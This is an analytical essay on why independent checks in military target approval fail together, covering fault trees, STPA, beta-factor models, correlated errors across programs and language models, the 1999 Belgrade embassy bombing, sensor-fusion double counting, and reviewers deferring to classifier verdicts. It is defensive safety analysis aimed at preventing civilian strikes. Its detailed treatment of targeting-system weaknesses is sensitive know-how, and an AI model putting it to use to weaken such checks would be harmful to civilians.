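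A probability of 0.1 in the tree therefore rests on different evidence, and stays accurate under different conditions, for each kind of event. A sample of old and new images could give the rate at which buildings change use, and that rate probably changes slowly. A careful test could measure the classifier's miss rate, but the result would apply only while the images in use resembled those in the test.

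### Independence, and checks that half work

Multiplying the three miss rates is correct only if one check missing an error does not make the next check more likely to miss it. The general rule for two events is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and P(B given A) may be much larger than P(B). Vesely and colleagues warn that when every cut set contains two or more events, the true failure probability may be far above the calculated one. Every cut set in the targeting example has four events, so 0.05 wrong approvals is close to a best case.

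Perception software is a particular concern. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) note in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* that its faults are often tied to the environment and that errors can spread from one module to the next. In Pai's example, the detector looks at 12 images of a sign and must recognise it in at least six. If it misses one image in ten and the misses are independent, as Pai assumes and argues, it will overlook the sign about once in 20,000 taxi operations. If whatever hid the sign in one image hid it in all 12, the detector would overlook it once in ten operations.

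Vesely and colleagues still consider the results useful for relative comparisons, such as which part matters most. That may not hold for perception systems. In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) modelled a car with two sensors, using realistic but invented data. They compared a fault tree with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which any event may influence others and each influence has its own probabilities. The fault tree treated heavy traffic and blocked views as independent, while the network accounted for heavy traffic blocking the view. When they ranked four conditions by how strongly each affected the chance of failure, blocked views came third in the fault tree and first in the network, so an engineer who relied on the fault tree might have worked on the wrong problem.

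Gansch and colleagues also show how a measured error rate can mislead someone who tries to lower it. In another invented example, a camera system missed fewer objects in bright scenes, but only because bright scenes usually had good weather. Brightening the pictures would have raised the share of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%, while shifting them towards medium brightness would have lowered it to 5.39%. Similarly, if recently reviewed target records were more accurate, the reviews might be the reason, or staff might have reviewed the easy sites first.

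The last premise of a fault tree is that each part either works or fails, so a view is either blocked or clear. Gansch and colleagues also used a network in which a view could be largely blocked, partly blocked or clear, and in which gates did not have to work perfectly. Removing heavy traffic would have eliminated the failures in their fault tree, but in the network it only reduced them to a little over a quarter of their previous level.

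The targeting tree has the same weakness. It assumes that a nomination always stops once a check rejects it, so a single perfect check would bring wrong approvals to zero. In US doctrine, however, the commander may proceed despite an agency's doubts. If just 1% of the wrong records that the checks catch went ahead anyway, there would be about 0.5 wrong approvals per 1,000 nominations, ten times the original figure. A classifier may also give a score, such as 0.6, instead of a plain rejection, and one reviewer may take that score as a warning while another takes it as support for the strike.

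### Accidents without a failed part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that many accidents in complex systems occur while every part works as specified, because the system as a whole does not keep its own behaviour within safe limits. She rejects the idea that accidents are mainly chains of failures. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. The analyst then asks how each control action could be unsafe: a controller might omit it, take it when it is dangerous, take it too early or too late, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst looks for the reasons a controller might do so, which often include a mistaken picture of the situation.

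In targeting, the control action is the approval of a strike, and the commander's picture of the site comes from the target record. An approval is unsafe if the site is civilian. One possible cause of an unsafe approval is that some imagery tools have had no connection to MIDB. If an analyst notes in one of these tools that a barracks has become a clinic, the database still returns the old record, and the commander approves the strike based on it. Each part has worked as its designers intended, so someone listing the ways each part can fail could easily overlook the missing link between them.

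Defenders of fault trees can answer that the method is not limited to broken parts, as the case of Beauregard's messengers shows. An analyst who knows about the missing link can enter it as a cause of outdated records. STPA does not produce probabilities, so it could show that the review interval and the classifier are both weak points, but not that improving one would prevent twice as many wrong approvals as improving the other. Whether that is a loss depends on how far one trusts the rates in the fault tree, and there is good reason to trust them less for learned software.

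STPA and fault trees can be combined. According to Gansch and colleagues, ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, recommends using STPA with an adapted form of fault tree and statistics on how often dangerous conditions occur. They consider both methods either too abstract for systems that involve AI or dependent on assumptions that can't be met, and prefer their own networks. Those networks need more data because the analyst must supply a probability for each combination of conditions. For target records, staff could reasonably start by drawing the control diagram, then look for missing links, such as the one between the imagery tools and the database, and add them to the fault tree. They could sample old imagery notes to estimate how many outdated records that link accounts for.

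## Common-cause failure, or why separate checks fail together

The estimate of 0.05 wrong approvals per 1,000 nominations assumes that the three checks miss errors independently, which they will not do if they share a weakness. Suppose a barracks became a clinic last year, and the image classifier and the human reviewer both look at a photograph from the year before. Both correctly recognise a barracks in the photograph, so both miss the error in the record. This is a common-cause failure, in which several checks fail for the same reason. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undo the effect of redundancy, which means having several parts do the same job.

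In a cascade, both checks also miss the error, but one failure causes the other. For example, the classifier labels a clinic "barracks" in an up-to-date photograph, and the reviewer accepts the label without studying the picture. A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone is enough to cause the unwanted event, such as the only valve feeding a reactor. A second valve would fix the single point of failure, and hiding the classifier's label until the reviewer has made a judgement would stop the cascade. Adding a second reviewer or hiding the label doesn't help when the classifier and the reviewers all rely on the same outdated photograph.

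### The beta-factor model

Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. It divides each check's miss rate, Q, into misses that strike all the parallel checks at once and misses that affect only that check. The beta factor, β, is the share that strikes all of them. Three checks then miss the same error with probability

P(all three miss) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

In the illustrative example of 1,000 nominated targets, each check misses one wrong record in ten. If β is also 0.1, the result is

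0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107

About 50 of the 1,000 records are wrong, so the expected number of wrong approvals per list rises from 0.05 to 0.54, or from one in every 20 lists to roughly one in every two. Shared misses account for 93% of the new figure. The version of the formula in PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, leaves out the term for independent misses.

| β | Probability that all three miss | Wrong approvals per 1,000 nominations |
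|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 |

At a β of 1, the three checks are worth no more than one.

An extra check also helps much less under this model. If misses were independent, a fourth check would reduce wrong approvals tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005. With a β of 0.1, it would reduce them only from 0.54 to 0.50, and adding more checks of the same kind would never bring them below 0.5. Halving β would reduce them to 0.29 with the same three checks.

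The simple model assumes that a shared cause makes either every check fail or none, but an old photograph might mislead the classifier and the reviewer without affecting a source based on intercepted calls. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible version, the alpha-factor model, which has separate parameters for two parts failing together, three parts, and so on. Bäckström, He and colleagues work for a company that sells risk software to the nuclear industry. They note that the usual models also require the parts in a group to be symmetrical, with the same failure data. This assumption suits three identical pumps better than a classifier, a fusion program and a person.

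A check is valuable when the cause of the other checks' shared failures doesn't affect it. Suppose 20% of the classifier's and the reviewer's misses come from the photographs they share, while the fusion check independently misses one error in ten. The probability that all three miss an error is then 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.08²) = 0.0026, which gives about 0.13 wrong approvals. That is a quarter of the number when a shared cause affects all three checks, even though the shared portion of misses is twice as large here.

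### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Having different people build each check separately might keep β low. Software engineers had the same hope for N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to one specification and the system takes the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the engineer who later developed STPA, tested that hope in 1984. Their 1986 journal paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes how 27 students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass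 its own set of 200 test cases before the experimenters accepted it. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a program that had already been run on several million.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been fewer than 130 joint failures. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of those cases. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same case.

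About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, some programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of 180 degrees, and forgot that an angle of zero also means a straight line. They made this mistake independently, because they had the same gap in their knowledge of geometry.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that the programs were short, that students had written them, and that other problems might give different results. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The question has become practical again because language models have made it easy to produce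 many versions of a program, and Shape of Code reports that people have begun to experiment with this.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. The chance that one program fails on a random input is the average of θ. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs their joint failure rate is

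E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E means the average over inputs, and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The independence calculation leaves out the variance, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, two programs from the same pool fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers never met.

The same reasoning applies to checks on target records. Suppose 90% of the wrong records in the illustrative example are easy, and each check misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each check misses 55% of them. A hard record might be a building that kept its walls and gate when its use changed. The average miss rate is still 0.1, but all three checks miss with probability 0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ ≈ 0.017, which gives 0.84 wrong approvals. The checks fail together even though nothing has broken and no check influences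 another.

For two checks that work in different ways, A and B, the covariance of their difficulties replaces the variance:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If errors that are hard for one check to catch tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the pair misses fewer errors than it would if the checks failed independently. For example, overhead imagery may not show that a former barracks is now a clinic, but a telephone directory may list it. Staff who want diverse checks should therefore compare which errors each one misses, since checks built by different people can still miss the same errors.

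### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of test results and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer a substantial share of the time. Related models agreed most, but one pair from different companies with no publicly stated connection agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so using better models may not remove the problem.

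Shared errors limit what voting can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If their errors were independent, that would happen on only about 0.003% of questions, even if every model were wrong half the time.

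*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured forecasting errors for three models, GPT-4o, a version of Claude and a version of Gemini, on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned, and it barely changed when the researchers excluded questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. For equally accurate forecasters, a standard formula converts a correlation r into an effective number of independent opinions:

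n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

Three people whose errors correlated at 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

These results concern text, and none tested intelligence reports. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) reported that image-recognition networks of different designs made very similar mistakes, but that the overlap with human mistakes was little above chance. If the same held for satellite images, a human reviewer would be a more useful check on a classifier than a second classifier would. But those networks are now old, and newer ones may make mistakes more like those people make.

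### What the checks in a targeting chain share

Public accounts of American targeting suggest five places to look for shared causes:

| Shared cause | Checks it could affect | Error they could miss together |
|---|---|---|
| One parent database | Fusion, human vetting, comparison with the no-strike list | A site that moved or changed use after the last update |
| One image archive | Image classifier, human vetting | A change since the last photograph, or one that is invisible from above |
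| One training set | Every model trained on it | A type of building that is rare or mislabelled in the training data |
| One supplier | Every tool that uses the supplier's code | A mistake in converting coordinates or matching records |
| One prior belief about a site | Analysts, reviewers, the commander | A civilian building in an area that everyone thinks of as military |

Removing one shared cause of failure can leave another in place. For example, two classifiers from competing suppliers may have learned from the same public photographs. Maven replaced six to ten older systems, which may have removed some mistakes in copying data between them, but an error in Maven could now reach work that used to run on separate software.

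The parent database, MIDB, is probably the most serious of the five because it supplies both the target lists and the no-strike lists. If nobody has entered a new school, the site can keep its old military label on the target list while the no-strike list has no entry to contradict it. A very similar failure happened in 1999.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three journalists and injured about 20 embassy staff. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency, about 300 metres away. Thomas Pickering, then under secretary of state, delivered the official American explanation in Beijing (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, 1999).

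The CIA had the target agency's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but needed coordinates. None of the three maps it used showed the agency. An intelligence officer took the street numbers of two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile to the east, drew parallel lines from those buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti, and assumed the numbers ran the same way on both streets. They did not, so the method placed the agency in the embassy's building.

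Staff then searched databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected places near the coordinates. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, but every database still had it at its old address, about four miles away. According to Pickering, the target and "no-hit" databases "were not independently constructed", so they duplicated the outdated address. Satellite images also showed no flag or seal on the building.

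The US European Command then reviewed the target by comparing the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst at the mapping agency had entered in the database. Tenet (1999), then the CIA's director, called this "a circular process" in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*. At the approval stage, senior officers asked whether the procurement agency was a legitimate target and how to limit damage nearby. Hamre (1999), then deputy secretary of defense, told Congress in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* that these officers did not normally question a target's location and assumed it was correct.

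The case combined a common cause with a cascade and a single point of failure. The databases shared an outdated address, so searching several of them was no better than searching one. The officer's mistake passed from one review to the next because, as Tenet testified, the target package contained no caution about how he had found the location. The European Command's comparison depended on a single database entry, so it could not detect an error in that entry.

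This would make β a poor summary in the illustrative example. Five of the 50 wrong records have the wrong location. If all three checks took the coordinates from the record, as the European Command's review did, all five would pass, however good the checks were at finding other errors. The other 45 records would add 0.48 wrong approvals, for a total of about 5.5.

Correct information was available in sources that the checks did not use. The embassy's address was in the telephone book and the diplomatic list, American officials had visited the building, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the new address. An intelligence officer who was not involved in choosing targets remembered that the procurement agency was a block away from the marked building. He telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike, but then left for training. When he called again on 7 May, the bomber was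 on its way. According to Tenet, the people in Europe understood him to mean that the building still belonged to the procurement agency.

Hamre pointed out that of more than 900 targets struck, this was the only one misidentified during target development, and concluded that the system had worked 99.9% of the time. But *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (Los Angeles Times, 1999) reported that it was also the only target the CIA had picked. Other organisations therefore developed almost all the targets behind the success rate, so the rate is weak evidence about the procedure that failed.

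China rejected this explanation. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) called it impossible that the United States did not know where the embassy was, and argued that American databases were frequently updated and clearly separated targets from no-hit sites. The American account of the databases comes from the government that carried out the strike, and Pickering admitted that some early American statements had been confused and contradictory. But officials at the *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* had already given its central point, that staff had put the wrong function at the wrong building. Whether or not the strike was deliberate, checking coordinates against the source they came from cannot reveal that the location is wrong.

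### Finding common causes, and guessing beta

Analysts begin by asking what the parts have in common. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, usually groups components that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For targeting, staff could trace every input to every check back to its origin and see which checks share a source. In Belgrade, tracing the target database and the no-hit list would have led to the same outdated address.

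An analyst who finds a shared cause can add it to the fault tree as one basic event under several gates. Suppose fusion and human vetting both rely on the database that supplied the 30 outdated records in the illustrative example, so neither can detect that the records are outdated. Only the classifier can then catch them, and it misses one in ten. Outdated records alone then lead to 3 wrong approvals, 100 times as many as in the original tree. The analyst doesn't need β for this calculation, because β is for shared causes that the analyst suspects but cannot list.

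When operators find a broken pump, the risk that similar pumps are also broken is higher than usual until those pumps have been tested. Bäckström and colleagues explain that successful tests allow operators to rule out a common cause. Similarly, with a β of 0.1, if staff find that the classifier passed a wrong record, there is an 11% chance that the other two checks passed it as well, compared with 1% if the misses were independent. One outdated record is therefore a good reason to re-examine others from the same source.

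β is often a guess. For nuclear plants, Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* draws on failure reports, and its 2020 update used the most recent 15 years of data. Even these data are too sparse to give separate parameters for each cause, according to Bäckström and colleagues, and the NRC warns that uncertainty can lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failures. Targeting checks have no comparable public record. In the running example, raising β from 0.01 to 0.5 multiplies the expected wrong approvals by 25, so the choice of β largely determines the result.

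But leaving β out is the same as setting it to zero, and the evidence from separately written programs, language models and Belgrade gives little support for that value. Reporting a range would be more honest, and testing could narrow it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify independence for software that must almost never fail, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. Checks that miss one error in ten are much easier to test. If staff planted 1,000 wrong records, about one would get past all three checks if the checks were independent, and about 11 would if β were 0.1. With only 100 planted records, the test could easily produce no joint miss in either case.

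The testers would have to choose carefully where to plant the errors. If they had changed an embassy's address in the Belgrade target database but left the correct one in the no-hit list, the comparison would have caught the error and the two databases would have looked independent. To reproduce the real failure, they would have needed to put the same wrong address in both.

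## Combining sensors and testing the combination

Sensor fusion, which combines several sources into one estimate, is one of the three checks in the illustrative fault tree. In the Belgrade case, the databases agreed only because they shared an outdated address. Such agreement can also mislead fusion software, and people are less likely to notice because it merges the agreeing reports into a single high-confidence estimate.

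### Which object, where it is, and what it is

Before software can combine two reports, it has to decide whether they describe the same object, a step engineers call association. If a radar is tracking a lorry, the software predicts where the lorry will be at the next measurement. Suppose these predictions are typically off by 10 metres. A new report 15 metres from the predicted position probably comes from the same lorry, and one 60 metres away probably does not. Engineers set a cut-off, or gate, that correct reports will pass 95% of the time, here about 20 metres. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple rule in which the software assigns each report to the closest known object whose gate it passes, and creates a new object if there is none.

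In a crowded place, the object closest to a sighting may be the wrong one to link it to. If a drone films soldiers unloading a truck between a barracks and a clinic, and the software links the sighting to the clinic, every later step will treat the sighting as evidence about the clinic.

To estimate a position, the software averages the measurements, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance (the average squared error). For example, one sensor is typically off by 10 metres and places a vehicle 500 metres along a road, while another is typically off by 20 metres and places it at 520. The variances are 100 and 400, so the weights are 80% and 20%, and the combined estimate is 504 metres. If the errors are independent, this estimate is typically off by about 9 metres, less than either sensor alone. The gain is larger when the sensors have different weaknesses, as when a radar measures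 distance well and a camera measures direction well.

To judge what the object is, the software can use Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the reports = odds before × L₁ × L₂

Each L is a likelihood ratio, the chance of receiving that report if the site is military divided by the chance of receiving it if the site is civilian. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by 10. A report equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however precise it is.

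### One report counted twice

Suppose the odds that a site is military are 1 to 10 before any reports arrive, a probability of about 9%. Two reports then describe it as military, and each, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the reports are independent, the odds become 1/10 × 10 × 10, or 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If the second report only repeats the first, its ratio is 1, because once the first report existed, the second would have arrived whether or not the site was military. The odds are then 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

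The correct ratio for a second report always depends on the first. It compares how likely the second report is for a military site and for a civilian one, given that the first has already arrived. In practice, staff may not know whether a source copied. Assume that each source, working alone, would report "military" for 50% of military sites and 5% of civilian ones:

| Chance that the second source copied the first | Probability that the site is military |
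|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 100% | 50% |

Even a 10% chance of copying removes much of the second report's value, because false reports about civilian sites are rare. When two sources make the same rare mistake, copying is a likely explanation.

### Why repetition is hard to see in a network

Computer networks often pass on only conclusions, such as a position or a probability, without the observations behind them. This makes a shared source harder to detect than in two documents, which an analyst can check for identical phrases. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) describes three ways in which separate estimates can become linked. Two stations may use the same data, either from a shared sensor or because they have exchanged estimates. Their sensors may interfere with each other. Or both stations may rely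 on the same prediction about how an object moves. If two trackers expect a lorry to drive straight on and it turns, both will be wrong in the same direction, even if they have never exchanged any data.

Intelligence staff face the same problem in circular reporting, in which an agency passes a report to an ally and later receives it back as apparent confirmation. Engineers call this "data incest" (Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, *Decentralized Data Fusion*). In an example from *State Estimation* (2026), two agents take turns sending each other their estimates, and each treats what it receives as independent.

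Counting the same evidence more than once can quickly make an estimate seem more accurate than it is. Suppose stations A and B each measure a position once, with independent errors of typically 100 metres. B sends its estimate to A, which combines the two correctly and reports a typical error of 71 metres. A sends the result back to B, which treats it as new evidence even though half of it came from B, and reports 58 metres. After six messages and no new measurements, the latest estimate has a reported error of 22 metres, but its real error is typically 73 metres.

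Such overconfidence also makes it harder to correct a mistake. Forsling and colleagues simulated a car and a truck that tracked a van and shared their estimates as if they were independent. The combined estimate was fairly accurate at first, but its calculated uncertainty became so small that new measurements received too little weight, and the estimate overshot when the van turned left. The same can happen with a site's identity. If the software counts the first report on the site three times, the odds that the site is military rise to 100 to 1. A new report that is ten times as likely for a civilian site would lower them only to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If the software had counted the first report once, the new report would have lowered the probability from 50% to 9%.

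Engineers can prevent repetition by restricting how the network operates. Julier's *Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion* describes networks that send every raw observation to every station. Some real systems do this, but it takes a lot of bandwidth and every link has to work. Engineers can also connect the stations so that only one path joins any two of them. Each link can then record what has already passed through it and subtract that information, but the network has no spare route if a link fails. Most large networks have several routes between stations, and Julier notes that in these networks no method using only local information can produce estimates that are optimal and do not understate their errors.

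### Covariance intersection and what it costs

If the dependence is unknown, software can use a combination rule that is safe for any amount of it. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed one in 1997, called covariance intersection. For a single quantity, such as distance along a road, the rule is

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

P₁ and P₂ are the variances of the two estimates, P is the variance reported for the combination, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The usual formula for independent estimates adds 1/P₁ and 1/P₂ in full. Covariance intersection adds only a fraction of each, and the fractions add up to one, so it cannot count shared information twice. The software chooses the ω that gives the most precise result. For positions on a map, the variances become covariance matrices, which describe the size of the errors in each direction and how the errors in different directions are related.

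*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the simplest example, with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. If they were independent, combining them would reduce the variance to 0.5. Covariance intersection instead gives a variance of 1, which is no improvement on either estimate alone. This is safe because the true variance of their average is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between the two errors. That variance is 0.5 when the errors are uncorrelated, 1 when they are identical, and never more than 1.

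This caution reduces precision by an amount that depends on the sensors. If one has a typical error of 10 metres and the other 20, covariance intersection discards the worse one. It works better with sensors that have different weaknesses. Suppose a radar has typical errors of 10 metres in distance and 40 metres sideways, while a camera has typical errors of 40 metres in distance and 10 metres sideways. Covariance intersection gives a typical error of about 14 metres in both directions. If the errors were independent, the correct figure would be about 10 metres.

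Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no better bound exists for two estimates whose dependence is completely unknown. Other methods may do better with three or more estimates. However, staff usually know something about the dependence and can use that knowledge to get a tighter estimate. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* describes the lost precision as "the price of not knowing the correlation" and gives it as a reason to measure the correlation.

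The guarantee also fails if the error given for an input is too small. If a record places a building 300 metres from its true position and gives an error of 10 metres, covariance intersection will not correct the position.

Julier extends the method to other kinds of probability, including the probability of an object's identity, by taking a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, the software multiplies the odds from the two sources and takes the square root. In the double-counting example, each source alone gives odds of 1 to 1, so the combination is also 1 to 1, or 50%. This is right if the second report repeats the first, but too low if the reports are independent. Any number of independent sources that each gave 50% would still combine to 50%, so a force using this rule could leave a real launcher alone despite good evidence.

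The rule also discounts evidence that a site is civilian. Suppose the odds start at 10 to 1 that a site on an old list is military, and two independent reports are each ten times as likely if the site is civilian as if it is military. The correct probability that the site is military is then 9%, but the geometric mean gives 50%. So although the rule avoids overconfidence in either direction, it can make an attack on a civilian site more likely.

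### Testing the combined estimate

Gammelli and colleagues describe several tests for fusion software and illustrate them with constructed examples. Press accounts of Maven report no results from such tests, so they offer little basis for judging how well its fusion works.

The most direct test compares the software's estimates with ground truth, which is facts that testers have established independently. They can park vehicles at surveyed positions, have the system estimate those positions, and divide each squared error by the variance that the system reported. The average should be about 1 in each direction. For the two stations that kept exchanging estimates, it would be about 11. This test can reveal double counting that nobody suspected, but the result applies only to conditions like those of the test. To test identifications, testers have to establish the true identities from sources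 outside the target database.

During operations nobody knows the true position, but software can compare each measurement with the one it predicted. It divides the squared gap by the variance it expected, and the average should again be about 1. Persistently large gaps suggest a faulty sensor, a camera that has shifted on its mount, or a clock error. In one of Gammelli and colleagues' examples, rain makes a camera fail this test intermittently, so the system gives the camera less weight until the rain stops.

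Gaps that are too small also deserve attention, and a monitor that looks only for large gaps will miss them. When station A first sends B's own data back to B, the average squared gap is only a third of what independent estimates would produce, and an exact copy would leave no gap. Small gaps are a reason to investigate but do not prove repetition, because engineers may have overestimated a sensor's noise. The test also fails when the prediction and the measurement share an error, for instance if a drone operator uses a record's wrong coordinates to choose which building to film.

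Testers can also leave out one sensor and see how much the result changes. This exposes heavy reliance on a single sensor, but it can make repetition look like support. Here are the results for the double-counting example, with software that treats all reports as independent:

| What the software uses | Reports really are independent | Second report repeats the first |
|---|---|---|
| Both reports | 91% | 91% |
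| One report left out | 50% | 50% |
| One origin left out, with everything derived from it | 50% | 9% |

Leaving out one report gives the same results in both cases. The results differ only when the testers remove an original observation along with every report that depends on it. That requires provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from and what was done to it.

Without provenance, ranking sources by how often they agree with the database can favour the worse source. In the illustrative example of 1,000 nominated targets, 50 records are wrong. Suppose an independent source confirms 95% of the correct records and, like the fusion check in the fault tree, 10% of the wrong ones. It confirms about 908 records, of which 5 are wrong. A source that copies the database confirms all 1,000, including the 50 wrong ones, and so ranks higher.

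Testers should also give the software conflicting reports. If two sensors with typical errors of 10 metres place a target 300 metres apart, the standard formula returns the midpoint, 150 metres from either report, with a typical error of 7 metres. The reported error depends only on the accuracy claimed for the sensors, not on whether their measurements agree. A gate should stop the software from combining such reports, and testers can check it by feeding in pairs like this. Conflicts about a target's identity can disappear too. If one report multiplies the odds by 10 and another divides them by 10, the probability returns to where it started, so a disputed site looks the same on screen as one that nobody has examined. The software should therefore display the conflict as well as the probability. These tests cover only conflicts that the testers think of, and cannot reveal a mistake that the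 reports share.

### The age of each input

Fusion software should place each measurement at the time the sensor took it, which may be well before it arrived. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a radar message that arrives 0.03 seconds after the measurement. If the software treats it as current, the estimate will be slightly wrong. Their solution is to keep a short history, insert the late measurement at the correct time, and recalculate everything after it.

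Years may pass between an observation and its entry in a target record. Suppose a clerk in 2026 enters a 2012 report that describes a building as a barracks. Software that sorts reports by date of entry will treat this as the latest information and may let it override a 2020 photograph showing that the building is a clinic. Sorting by date of observation would prevent this.

Old evidence should also count for less. For a moving vehicle, the software increases the variance as time passes. For a building, it needs an estimate of how often buildings change use. If 2% of military buildings become civilian each year, the invented rate used earlier, and no civilian building becomes military, two independent reports that justified a 91% probability that a building was military when new justify just under 70% after 14 years. More reports from the same year could not raise this above 75%, because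 only 75% of the buildings that were military then would still be military.

Testers can change the date of one input by ten years and run the software again. If the result stays the same, the software is ignoring age, at least for that input. The test does not show whether the dates are correct. A record may carry the date of its last edit, even if the editor only corrected a spelling and the photograph behind the record is much older. A single date on a fused estimate can also hide the age of older inputs, so the estimate should include the observation date of every input.

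### An accurate position for a fishing boat

A targeting system can get an object's location right and its identity wrong, or the reverse. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the military sensor maker HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, describes an invented case in which software classifies boats seen through a submarine's periscope. A harpoon on a fishing boat makes the software more confident that the boat is military, but not confident enough for a clear decision. A heat map then shows the operator that the software relied on the harpoon. The case illustrates how such a display should work but does not test whether operators would notice the mistake.

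Suppose a radar and a second camera are also tracking the boat. Its position is accurate to within a few metres, the gaps between predictions and measurements are the expected size, and all the data are only seconds old. Leaving out any one sensor barely changes the estimated position. The boat passes every test of location, but these tests don't show whether it is military. If the software combines location and identity in one confidence score, an operator may think the boat's identity is well established when only its location is.

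The second camera may not help with identity either, even if it comes from another manufacturer and shares no data with the first. Suppose each camera's software labels 90% of military boats and 9% of civilian boats "military", so a "military" label has a likelihood ratio of 10. If both make their mistakes on the same civilian boats, the ones with harpoons, the second label adds almost nothing. With starting odds of 1 to 10 that a boat is military, two "military" labels should raise the probability to about 50%, but software that assumes the labels are independent will give 91%.

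The cameras would pass even a test that removed one origin at a time, because each took its own picture. The harpoon itself links their mistakes, which would count as shared misses in the beta factor. Testers could find the problem by showing both cameras several fishing boats with harpoons. During an operation, the crew would need evidence that doesn't depend on what is on deck, such as whether the boat is hauling nets.

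## Human review as a check

Human vetting is the last of the three checks in the illustrative example. It misses only one wrong record in ten if the reviewer identifies each site without relying on the software's conclusion. Such independence is hard to ensure because every wrong record that reaches the reviewer has already passed both software checks, and the reviewer may know this.

Suppose the reviewer simply accepts the software's conclusion in a share *d* of cases, and otherwise misses one error in ten. For errors that the software has passed, the reviewer's miss rate is

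d + (1 − d) × 0.1

Of the 50 wrong records in 1,000 nominations, an average of 0.5 get past both software checks. A reviewer who never defers lets through a tenth of those, or 0.05 wrong approvals. A reviewer who defers a quarter of the time lets through about 0.16, and one who always defers lets through all 0.5.

An ordinary accuracy test could fail to distinguish a reviewer who checks records independently from one who copies the classifier's verdicts. If testers show reviewers 100 wrong records with the classifier's verdicts attached, and the classifier has caught 90 of them, a reviewer who copies every verdict would also catch 90. So would a careful reviewer who ignores the verdicts and misses one in ten. Of the ten records the classifier missed, the first reviewer would catch none and the second about nine, so testers need to score those ten separately.

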